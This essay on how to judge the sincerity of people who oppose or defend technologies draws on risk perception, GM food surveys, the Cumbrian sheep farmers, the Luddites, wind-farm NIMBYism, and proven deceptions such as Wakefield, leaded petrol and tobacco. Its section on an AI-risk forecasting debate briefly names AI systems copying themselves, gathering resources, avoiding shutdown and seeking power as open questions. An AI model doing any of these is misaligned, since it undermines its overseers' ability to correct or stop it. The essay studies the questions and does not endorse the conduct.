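In Little and Nunnari's second study, the effect of having a side varied little with party, strength of party loyalty or earlier opinion. They tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person. They also suggest, more speculatively, that researchers who worry about how ordinary voters reason should worry more about politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing.

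In disputes about technology, campaigners, company spokespeople, lobbyists and the scientists who regularly testify for one side often know which side they are on before they open a new study, and they read it partly to find something they can use. This applies to a chemical company's press officer as much as to the organiser of a campaign against its products. In the experiments, people randomly assigned a side to argue became more convinced of it. An advocate's evident conviction is therefore weak evidence that the case is good, and equally weak evidence that the advocate is lying.

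Most members of the public never have to argue for or against a technology, so when they divide over one, as the nanotechnology participants did, the better first guess is that they started from different beliefs or trust different people. That guess can be wrong, since Thaler's participants showed some bias without arguing. It could also stop being true of a particular person, such as a resident who starts reading about the data centre out of curiosity and a month later agrees to speak for the opposition.

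The experiments can't show how much of a real advocate's conviction came from advocacy. Little and Nunnari assigned sides at random, but most campaigners choose theirs, some because of what they have already read. If Iris joined the campaign against the data centre, she would probably read new studies less fairly than she read the first two, but her opinion of the wells would still be based on those two.

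## Sincere opposition: values, trust and open interests

Studies of real controversies find several kinds of opponents who can be sincere. Some have different beliefs or levels of trust. Others care about things that death counts leave out, know less than they think, or openly say that they expect to lose their livelihood or have their view spoiled.

### Few deaths and a high risk

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. A group of students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, each ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

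Both lay groups called nuclear power the greatest risk even though they thought it killed very few people. When the researchers asked them how many Americans each item on the list killed in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so an overestimate of deaths doesn't explain their ranking.

Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) explains why experts and lay people rate risks differently. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths fairly closely. Lay people's ratings depended more on a cluster of qualities that Slovic called dread: whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether those exposed to it had any control, and whether the people who bore the risk also got the benefit. A second cluster covered whether a hazard was new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored badly on almost all of these qualities.

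A sensible person might judge a risk by more than the expected number of deaths. Suppose one power plant kills ten of its own well-paid workers every year. Another harms nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 neighbours who get none of its electricity. The expected number of deaths is ten a year in both cases, so the plants are equally risky by that measure, but someone who also gives weight to consent, fairness or the loss of a whole town will prefer the first. No study of reactor safety could show that this preference is a mistake.

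Values don't explain all of the disagreement. The lay groups also expected a disastrous year at nuclear plants to kill very large numbers of people, a factual claim that an engineer could dispute. Opposition may also cause some of the dread that seems to explain it. In a 2000 study by Slovic and three colleagues, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then rated its risks lower, though they had read nothing new about the risks. A general liking or dislike of the technology seems to influence both judgements. Someone who objects to a technology as unfair may have disliked it first and noticed the unfairness afterwards, much as Martin did with the wells.

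### Opposing a food whatever its benefits

Some opponents say that no balance of risks and benefits would win them over. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed 859 American adults about the genetic engineering of plants and animals. After the researchers excluded people who had contradicted themselves, 64 percent of the rest opposed the technology. Of these opponents, 71 percent, or almost half of everyone surveyed, agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called this group absolutists.

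Participants also imagined someone eating a genetically modified (GM) food, such as a tomato with inserted genes that keep it fresh. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolutists averaged 5.5 for disgust, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents are "evidence insensitive" and that arguments about risks and benefits won't influence them.

The survey can't show that, because it gave participants no evidence to respond to. Hicks (2016) makes this objection in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, and adds that people can have good reasons that don't depend on the size of the risks and benefits. They may think shoppers have a right to know what they are eating, that the benefits go to a few large companies while small farmers carry the risks, or that industry controls the decisions. Such people still respond to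 evidence that bears on their reasons. If a resident opposes the data centre because she believes the council never held a vote, a new water study wouldn't change her mind, but evidence that there had been a vote might.

Hicks also objects that the researchers treated the two sides differently. They didn't look for supporters whose enthusiasm was just as absolute, so we can't tell from the survey whether opponents are more stubborn than supporters.

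In another reply, *No Absolutism Here*, the psychologists Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the original data and found that the absolutists' support for restrictions on GM food depended heavily on how risky they thought it was, with a coefficient of 0.56. The coefficient for disgust was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived risk mattered slightly less to the other opponents, at 0.41, which is the opposite of what you would expect if absolutists didn't care about consequences.

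The absolutists may have agreed that the benefits of GM food were irrelevant because they thought it was harmful and couldn't picture it doing good. Gray and Schein use the example of whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, because of the harm to children and because they can't picture a world in which the practice does good. The original team rejected the reanalysis in a reply titled *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

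*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* later reported five studies that tested the explanation more directly, looking at people who agreed with the key statement. Most of them either misunderstood it or couldn't give a valid answer. Once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it, almost no absolutists remained. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

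The first team still defends the idea. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries. Most opponents again said they would want a ban regardless of the consequences (81 percent in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France). These people were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it than other opponents, so the answer does identify a more committed group. But they are still only saying what they would do, and the five studies give good reason to think that many of them are wrong.

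People can imagine a safe food much more easily than they can believe a scientist who says the food on the shelf is safe. Whether they believe the scientist depends on who the scientist is and what happened the last time they were told a food was safe.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of north-west England. It came from Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power plant that had exploded the week before. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found that lamb from the Cumbrian fells contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. Similar restrictions followed in Scotland. Together, the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the country's flock, according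 to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

The ministry's scientists expected the problem to pass quickly because caesium binds to clay, where grass can't take it up. But the fells are mostly acid peat, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating it. The three-week ban became indefinite, and the government didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

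The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and published his account in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He found that they had come to distrust the official scientists and could explain why. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral on the ground to soak up the caesium and fenced sheep onto the test plots. The farmers warned them that hill sheep do badly in pens. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers thought no hill sheep would eat.

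The farmers had an older grievance too. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at the Sellafield nuclear site, then called Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast. Many farmers suspected that some of their caesium came from Sellafield and that the government was blaming Chernobyl to hide this. Scientists told them that the caesium had Chernobyl's chemical fingerprint. The scientists later acknowledged that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from weapons tests and other sources, including the 1957 fire.

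The farmers had learned from a record of failed predictions to treat an official reassurance as almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule). The neighbour who dismissed six water studies did the same, but only on a suspicion about the consultants. The farmers could also tell when a scientist was being candid. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a local representative of the farmers' union: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

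Wynne concluded more broadly that trust in science depends on people's social relationships and identities, which official advice can threaten. A sceptical review in Times Higher Education, *Woolly thinking in the field*, accepted that the scientists had used a false model and ignored good advice, but questioned whether social identities were needed to explain what happened. The simpler explanation seems enough here, since anyone would lose confidence in advisers who were wrong about the soil and ignored advice about sheep.

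The farmers' case may not fully apply to GM food. The farmers had spent their lives on those hills and had expert knowledge without the title, whereas a shopper who distrusts GM food has usually never bred a plant. Wynne (2008), answering critics of his work, objected to treating such disputes as contests over who knows more, when the public may have different concerns from the experts and see a different meaning in the issue. Even if he is right, a shopper who says a food causes cancer is making a claim about the food, and her distrust of the company isn't evidence for it.

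### Knowing little and feeling sure

Defenders of a technology most like to attribute opposition to ignorance, and for GM food there is some evidence for this. Fernbach, Light and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. Participants then took a true-or-false quiz on general science, with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The stronger people's opposition, the worse they did on the quiz and the better they thought they understood GM food.

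The pattern is real but weaker than the paper's title suggests. Quiz scores could run from −45 to +45, and each step up the seven-point scale of opposition went with a drop of 1.35 points. The most extreme opponents would therefore score about 8 points lower than people with no opposition. The correlation is roughly −0.2, so many strong opponents know more science than many supporters. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy. In France and Germany, strong opponents also felt surer of their knowledge, but the drop in their actual knowledge was not statistically significant. For climate change, neither relationship was significant.

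Opponents may have reasons that a science quiz doesn't measure, like the ones Hicks describes, and Fernbach and colleagues asked another group of participants about this. Seventy-three percent of those with any concern gave food safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents were more likely to do so than moderate ones. Objections about fairness and consent are genuine, but they don't seem to be most opponents' main reason for opposing GM food. Most opponents think it will make them ill, which fits the finding that perceived risk predicts their views. Nearly all the scientists who have studied the question disagree with them.

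Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, complained in an article for the campaign group GMWatch that the paper seemed to confirm the low opinion that promoters of biotechnology have of their critics. A British survey partly answers that complaint because, unlike the American one, it could separate keen supporters from people who were merely unopposed. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, asked more than 2,000 adults whether people exaggerate the benefits of genetic science and whether those in charge of it can be trusted. People at both extremes were more confident than moderates that they understood the science, but only the most positive group was right.

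Other surveys found a less consistent link between confidence and opposition. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who thought they knew more were more likely to say that GM food was safe. In *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, the most confident participants were more often extremely negative (about 21 percent, compared with 10 to 14 percent of the others), but about four in five of them were not.

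Whatever its size, the effect counts against a charge of lying, because a person who knows little and feels sure has no reason to hide anything.

### The weak record of the deficit model

The deficit model, which treats public opposition as a shortage of knowledge and so predicts that information will reduce it, has a poor record. Surveys from many countries find that people who know more science like it more, but the relationship is weak. Efforts to change attitudes to GM food by explaining it have mostly had small effects, and some have made them more negative. In the nanotechnology experiment, the two paragraphs moved people in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

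The failures may have more to do with brief, general information than with information as such. In 2019 Jonathon McPhetres and three colleagues reported that people who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more favourable to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which an AI system answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower, though some people consider such beliefs impossible to change. A leaflet can't answer each reader's reasons, because its writer doesn't know them.

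The main alternative to the deficit model is that people take their view of a technology from their political side. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, compared the two explanations on 17 contested issues in samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans. The table gives some of the correlations, with the first sample before the second. A positive figure for party means that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to hold the view the researchers classed as pro-science.

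| Issue | Correlation with party | Correlation with science knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.45, −0.27 | 0.05, 0.15 |
| Safety of vaccines | −0.12, −0.18 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| Nuclear power | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.09 |
| Safety of GM food | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.23, 0.18 |

Party predicts belief about global warming much better than knowledge does, but knowledge is the better predictor of views on GM food, where party predicts almost nothing. Anyone who generalises from climate change to all technology disputes will therefore get GM food wrong. Pennycook and colleagues recommend better science education, and the GM food figures give that some support. But the correlation between knowledge and views on GM food is 0.23, which means that knowledge accounts for about 5 percent of the variation, and religious belief predicted doubts about GM food just as well. Most of the difference between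 supporters and opponents must have other sources, presumably including values and trust, which a knowledge quiz doesn't measure.

### The Luddites were right about themselves

Some opponents know what a technology will do to them. The croppers of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears, a skilled and well-paid trade. Two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, could do the work with far less labour. The croppers asked Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted such machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. In 1812 croppers began breaking into mills at night and smashing the frames, in the name of an imaginary leader called Ludd.

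The Luddite movement started in 1811 among stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, who had worked with knitting frames for generations. They broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods, and often left other frames in the same village alone. "Luddite" now means someone who fears technology in general, which misdescribes the original Luddites.

The croppers' forecast was accurate. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson cites figures the trade compiled in 1817. The number of gig mills in Yorkshire had risen from 5 to 72 in about a decade. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The machines weren't the only cause, since the end of the Napoleonic Wars had also cut demand for cloth, but the trade never recovered.

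Defenders of the machines were also right when they said that mechanization would make cloth cheaper and the country richer. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should bear the losses from the change, not about the facts, and the croppers said openly that they didn't want to bear them. They hid their faces because Parliament had made frame-breaking a hanging offence, but unlike Cole, they were open about their interest. This openness doesn't excuse what some of them did, which included murdering a mill owner, but it let listeners weigh their case knowing exactly what they stood to lose.

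### Wind farms and the "NIMBY" charge

The modern version of the accusation is "NIMBY", short for "not in my back yard", meaning that people favour something in principle but oppose it near their homes for selfish reasons. Wind power seems to be a clear example. In Britain in the early 2000s, around 80 percent of people told pollsters they supported it, but developers built only about a quarter of the capacity they had contracts for.

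Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett pointed out in 2005 that the gap between public support for wind power and opposition to local wind farms can exist without any NIMBYs. Most residents may be mildly in favour but stay home from the planning meeting, while the minority who dislike wind farms everywhere attend. Other residents support wind power only under certain conditions, such as the protection of particular landscapes, and pollsters rarely ask about these conditions.

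In *Wind power and the NIMBY-myth* (2000), the Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink defined a NIMBY strictly as someone who wants wind turbines built, but somewhere else, so that others carry the burden. Few opponents in his surveys fitted this definition. Some disliked turbines anywhere, some began in favour but turned against a scheme because of how the developer went about it, and others thought the particular site was a bad one. People's views of a local scheme depended mostly on how they expected the turbines to look in that landscape. Wolsink's later work also stressed whether they considered the decision fair.

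Charles Warren and colleagues found that the people living nearest to some existing wind farms in Scotland and Ireland were the most favourable towards them. If self-interest were the main cause of opposition, these residents should have objected most. Their support could partly come from getting used to the turbines, since support often dips during planning and recovers once the turbines are running.

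The psychologist Patrick Devine-Wright proposed an alternative to the "NIMBY" explanation of local opposition: people become attached to places and resist changes that seem to spoil what those places mean to them. He and Yuko Howes tested this in 2010 in two neighbouring towns in north Wales facing the same offshore wind farm plan. In Llandudno, a resort proud of its bay, residents who were more attached to the town were more hostile to the plan. In Colwyn Bay, which its residents described as run-down, attachment made little difference. It mattered whether the turbines clashed with residents' idea of their town, since neither distance from the turbines nor attachment alone can explain the contrast.

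This research shows that NIMBYism is a poor explanation of opposition in general, but some opponents may still be NIMBYs. Surveys may miss some of them, because people know that a selfish objection sounds bad. Opponents can also have a real interest at stake. Stephen Gibbons estimated in 2015 that a visible wind farm in England and Wales lowers house prices within two kilometres by about 5 or 6 percent. Someone like Helen, who expects her house to lose value, may be right. Calling her a NIMBY doesn't answer her objection, and it is inaccurate if she has never said that she wants the project built elsewhere.

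### Eight weeks of argument about AI

If honest people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long and careful exchange should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in April and May 2023 with one of the widest disagreements about any technology, whether AI will destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, was published in 2025.

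The institute recruited 22 people, eleven sceptics and eleven who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts. The concerned group were mostly researchers in AI safety or related fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the project, had recommended many of them. All 22 estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

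The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

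| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI kills over 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent |
| AI beats humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent |
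| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates hardly moved. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. A witness as good as Iris multiplies a listener's odds by 4, so a sceptic would have needed about four independent witnesses like her to reach the concerned group's final estimate.

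Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and the participants were following the news.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Misunderstanding wasn't the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys.

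Different expectations about the next few years explained little more of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared about how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics cared about evidence of AI systems seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies.

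As the table shows, both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of something terrible happening within a thousand years. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements reflected a more general difference in what the two groups reasoned from. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to follow a chain of argument to an unfamiliar conclusion. Both starting points are reasonable ways to set a prior, but they lead to very different estimates.

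The numbers may also look more precise than the beliefs behind them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Two people who know only this could defensibly give different probabilities of rolling a star, one saying one in six and the other four in six. Several participants said their own long-range forecasts were rough guesses.

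People whose estimates of a risk differ widely may still agree on what to do about it. Some sceptics considered a 1 percent risk high, and one said that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

### What a lasting disagreement shows

Davis inferred from stubborn disagreements that people usually want something besides the truth. The AI project is a better test of that inference than an ordinary quarrel because its participants had plenty of time, understood each other and could see each other's estimates, which removed several innocent explanations for disagreement. By Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners in that position could keep disagreeing only if their priors differed, and the participants attributed much of their disagreement to different starting points.

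That doesn't show that they were unbiased. Someone who has built a career on AI safety has a reason to keep thinking it's important, and a forecaster known for calm judgement has a reason not to be seen panicking. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible cause and can't rule it out, because a wish and a prior belief can produce the same behaviour. The sceptics had also given low estimates in an earlier tournament run by the same institute, which included months of debate. Because the institute chose people who still disagreed after that, it was bound to select some who don't change their minds easily.

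Specialists who argue about their own research also change their minds less than one might hope. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent. About 34 percent said at least one side's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said neither side's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated, often because each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions.

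A disagreement can be useful even if it never ends. In *Productive Disagreement among Motivated Reasoners*, Hicks imagines a critic who dislikes a scientist's hypothesis and so looks for a weak assumption in it. The scientist does more research and defends the assumption to everyone's satisfaction but the critic's. Everyone else now understands the evidence better, and perhaps nobody would have examined the assumption if the critic hadn't disliked the hypothesis. The disagreement becomes unproductive if the critic then repeats the same point for years as though no one had answered it, or if the scientist claims a certainty she doesn't have and attributes the critic's doubts only to his values.

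If two people still disagree after a fair exchange, that is weak evidence about either one's sincerity. How they disagree is more informative. The sceptics and the concerned group were able to state each other's case, and they named in advance what would change their minds. Some of those questions will be settled by 2030, and observers can then check whether people whose predictions were wrong change their minds as they said they would.

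## Deliberate deception and paid opposition

Some people in technology disputes say things they don't believe or hide who is paying them. Journalists, historians and courts have caught both opponents and defenders of new technologies doing this. The proof has usually come from outside the public argument, in a private letter, a payment or an original record.

### Margarine

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented margarine, a cheap butter substitute made from beef fat, in 1869. American factories took it up in the 1870s, and dairy farmers fought it for decades. Calestous Juma recounts the fight in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), his study of resistance to new technology. Dairy interests spread stories that margarine was filthy and caused disease, and they lobbied for laws against it. In 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and made manufacturers and shops buy expensive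 licences. A few states required sellers to dye it pink, until the Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's pink law in 1898.

The dairy farmers' one good complaint was that some grocers sold yellow margarine as butter. But butter makers also used yellow dye, because butter is pale in winter, and the 1886 law expressly allowed it. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. These changes did more to make margarine unattractive than to protect shoppers from fraud.

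Some campaigners against margarine were open about their aims. Wisconsin's dairy commissioner, who was about as candid as the croppers of Yorkshire, told a congressional committee that he wanted to drive the margarine makers out of business. The health stories about margarine were mostly baseless, but nobody has shown that the farmers who repeated them knew that. The campaign is a clear case of an industry using the law against a competitor, but the evidence that its members lied is much weaker.

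### The war of the currents

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison's company supplied direct current. George Westinghouse was taking its customers with alternating current, which could travel much further at a reasonable cost. In June 1888 the electrical engineer Harold Brown wrote to a New York newspaper to demand strict limits on alternating current, which he described as a deadly danger to the public. He said he had no commercial interest in the matter.

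That July, Brown gave a demonstration at Columbia College. He shocked a dog with up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Some in the audience objected that the first shocks had already weakened the dog. Brown later killed calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory, and obtained Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chair, which linked his opponent's product with death.

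In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that Edison's company and another of Westinghouse's rivals had been helping him, including with the purchase of the generators. Brown had hidden this help, so he acted in bad faith even if he believed everything he said about the danger.

Edison probably believed that alternating current was dangerous. In 1886 he told a colleague in a private letter that Westinghouse was certain to kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He had no reason to pretend in private, and the letter matches what he said in public. High-voltage alternating current was also killing people. In October 1889 a crowd in Manhattan watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in the overhead wires. The stolen letters exposed a hidden sponsor, but engineers still had to work out how dangerous the current was and how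 to make it safe.

### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the leading medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues. It described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight had linked the start of the problems to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield told a press conference that children should have separate vaccines instead, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

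The journalist Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* in 2004 that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had arranged funding for Wakefield's research, and that some of the children were involved in the case. Ten of the co-authors then withdrew the paper's suggestion of a link. Official records later showed that Wakefield had received more than £400,000 for his work on the litigation. He had also applied for a patent on his own measles vaccine, and he had not told *The Lancet*'s readers about any of this.

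After a long hearing, Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, found in 2010 that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and struck him off the medical register. *The Lancet* retracted the paper the same year. The hearing also revealed details from the children's medical records, which Deer compared with the paper. He published his findings in the *British Medical Journal* in 2011. The paper described all twelve children as normal before the vaccine, but the records of five showed earlier concerns. It described nine as having regressive autism, in which a child loses skills, but three of them had no autism diagnosis. One child's father told Deer that the paper's account of his son was a fabrication. Wakefield denies fraud.

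The exposure gave people a good reason to ignore the paper, but it couldn't show that the vaccine was safe. Other researchers did that by studying far more children. In a Danish study published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the vaccine.

### Leaded petrol

Defenders of new products have hidden dangers in the same ways. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped knocking in car engines, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The company and its partners sold it as "Ethyl", leaving "lead" out of the name.

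In October 1924 five workers died after breathing tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Thomas Midgley met reporters, rubbed the liquid on his hands, inhaled its vapour for about a minute, and told them he could do this every day without harm. In early 1923 he had written in a letter that a year's work with organic lead had affected his lungs, and he had gone to Florida to recover.

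Midgley also told other chemists in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. The historian William Kovarik has shown that Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, had tested and promoted alcohol for the same purpose a few years earlier. Alcohol had drawbacks, including the quantity needed, but it worked, and no company could control it with a patent. Midgley's statements are hard to explain as honest mistakes, because they contradicted his own experience and results.

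A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, and recommended further study. Robert Kehoe was the leading researcher for most of the next forty years, and his laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Kehoe argued that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level. As evidence, he cited the lead found in Mexican villagers who lived far from cars, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people in industrial countries carried far more lead than was natural.

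Unlike Midgley, Kehoe may have meant everything he said. He demanded very strong proof that lead did harm and accepted weak evidence that it didn't, as Martin did with his two studies. Whether or not Kehoe was sincere, the delay lasted decades. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

### The tobacco documents

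The best-documented case of deception by an industry concerns cigarettes. In January 1954, after experiments linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, the main American tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research into the question.

Tobacco companies' private papers contradicted their public statements. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1969 someone at the same company wrote that "doubt is our product". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that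 they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

A former law-firm employee leaked thousands of Brown & Williamson documents that year, and state lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages. The federal government used these documents in suing the industry for fraud. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that they had lied for about fifty years about the diseases smoking causes, addiction, their control of nicotine levels and the harm smoke does to other people. She also found that they had sold "light" cigarettes as safer when they knew they weren't, falsely denied aiming their advertising at the young, and suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

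The companies' internal papers mattered because fraud requires intent. Epidemiologists could show that the companies were wrong about cancer, but only the papers showed that the companies knew this and were not sincerely mistaken.

| Case | Side | What the proof rested on | What it proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Opponent of alternating current | Stolen letters | Hidden backers |
| Wakefield | Opponent of a vaccine | Payment records and the children's medical records | Hidden payment and false data |
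| Midgley | Defender of leaded petrol | His own letter and earlier experiments | He knew of harm and of an alternative |
| Tobacco companies | Defenders of cigarettes | Leaked papers and papers released in lawsuits | They knew their denials were false |

Nobody proved any of these cases from a speaker's tone or from how well the conclusion suited the speaker. The proof came late, about a year after Brown's first letter, six years after Wakefield's paper and forty years after the "Frank Statement". A listener in 1960 could not have read the tobacco companies' memos, so the lack of proof at the time was poor evidence that the companies were honest.

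### Hired crowds and invented comments

Astroturfing means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a "grassroots" one.

In 2017 and 2018, people in matching orange shirts filled seats at New Orleans council hearings to support a gas power plant that Entergy, the local electricity company, wanted to build. The Lens, a local news site, revealed that many were actors paid about $60 each to attend and $200 for a speaking part. Entergy had hired a public relations firm, which had hired a company that supplies crowds. The council fined Entergy $5 million but let it build the plant.

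Both sides of a dispute can fake public support. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, mostly through contractors who attached real people's names to comments those people had never seen. The investigators did not find that the companies knew about the forgery, though the companies had ignored warning signs. A nineteen-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

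Many people also commented sincerely. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, identified about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves, and 99.7 percent of them opposed repeal. People who write their own comments aren't a representative sample of the public, but anyone who dismissed the opponents because of the student's forgeries would also have dismissed several hundred thousand sincere people.

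### Bootleggers and Baptists

People may campaign honestly for a cause that an interested party is secretly supporting. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard account in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In parts of the American South, the law banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day.

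The Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat without embarrassment, while the bootleggers supply money and persistence because they gain a lot from the rule. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of support are more likely to pass and to last. The two groups don't have to meet or even know about each other.

At the town meeting, the landowner who pays Cole is a bootlegger. He and Iris both want the council to refuse. If a reporter uncovers the payments, Cole's testimony becomes worthless, but Iris's reading of the two studies is no weaker, because she didn't rely on Cole and would have said the same thing without the landowner.

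A bootlegger does affect the details of a rule. Changes that Congress made to the Clean Air Act in 1977 led regulators to require new coal power plants to fit scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that many plants could have cut sulphur more cheaply by burning cleaner coal from the western states. The scrubber rule suited eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who wanted to keep their customers. Environmentalists, who wanted cleaner air, were right that sulphur was harmful, but they helped pass an expensive rule for reducing it.

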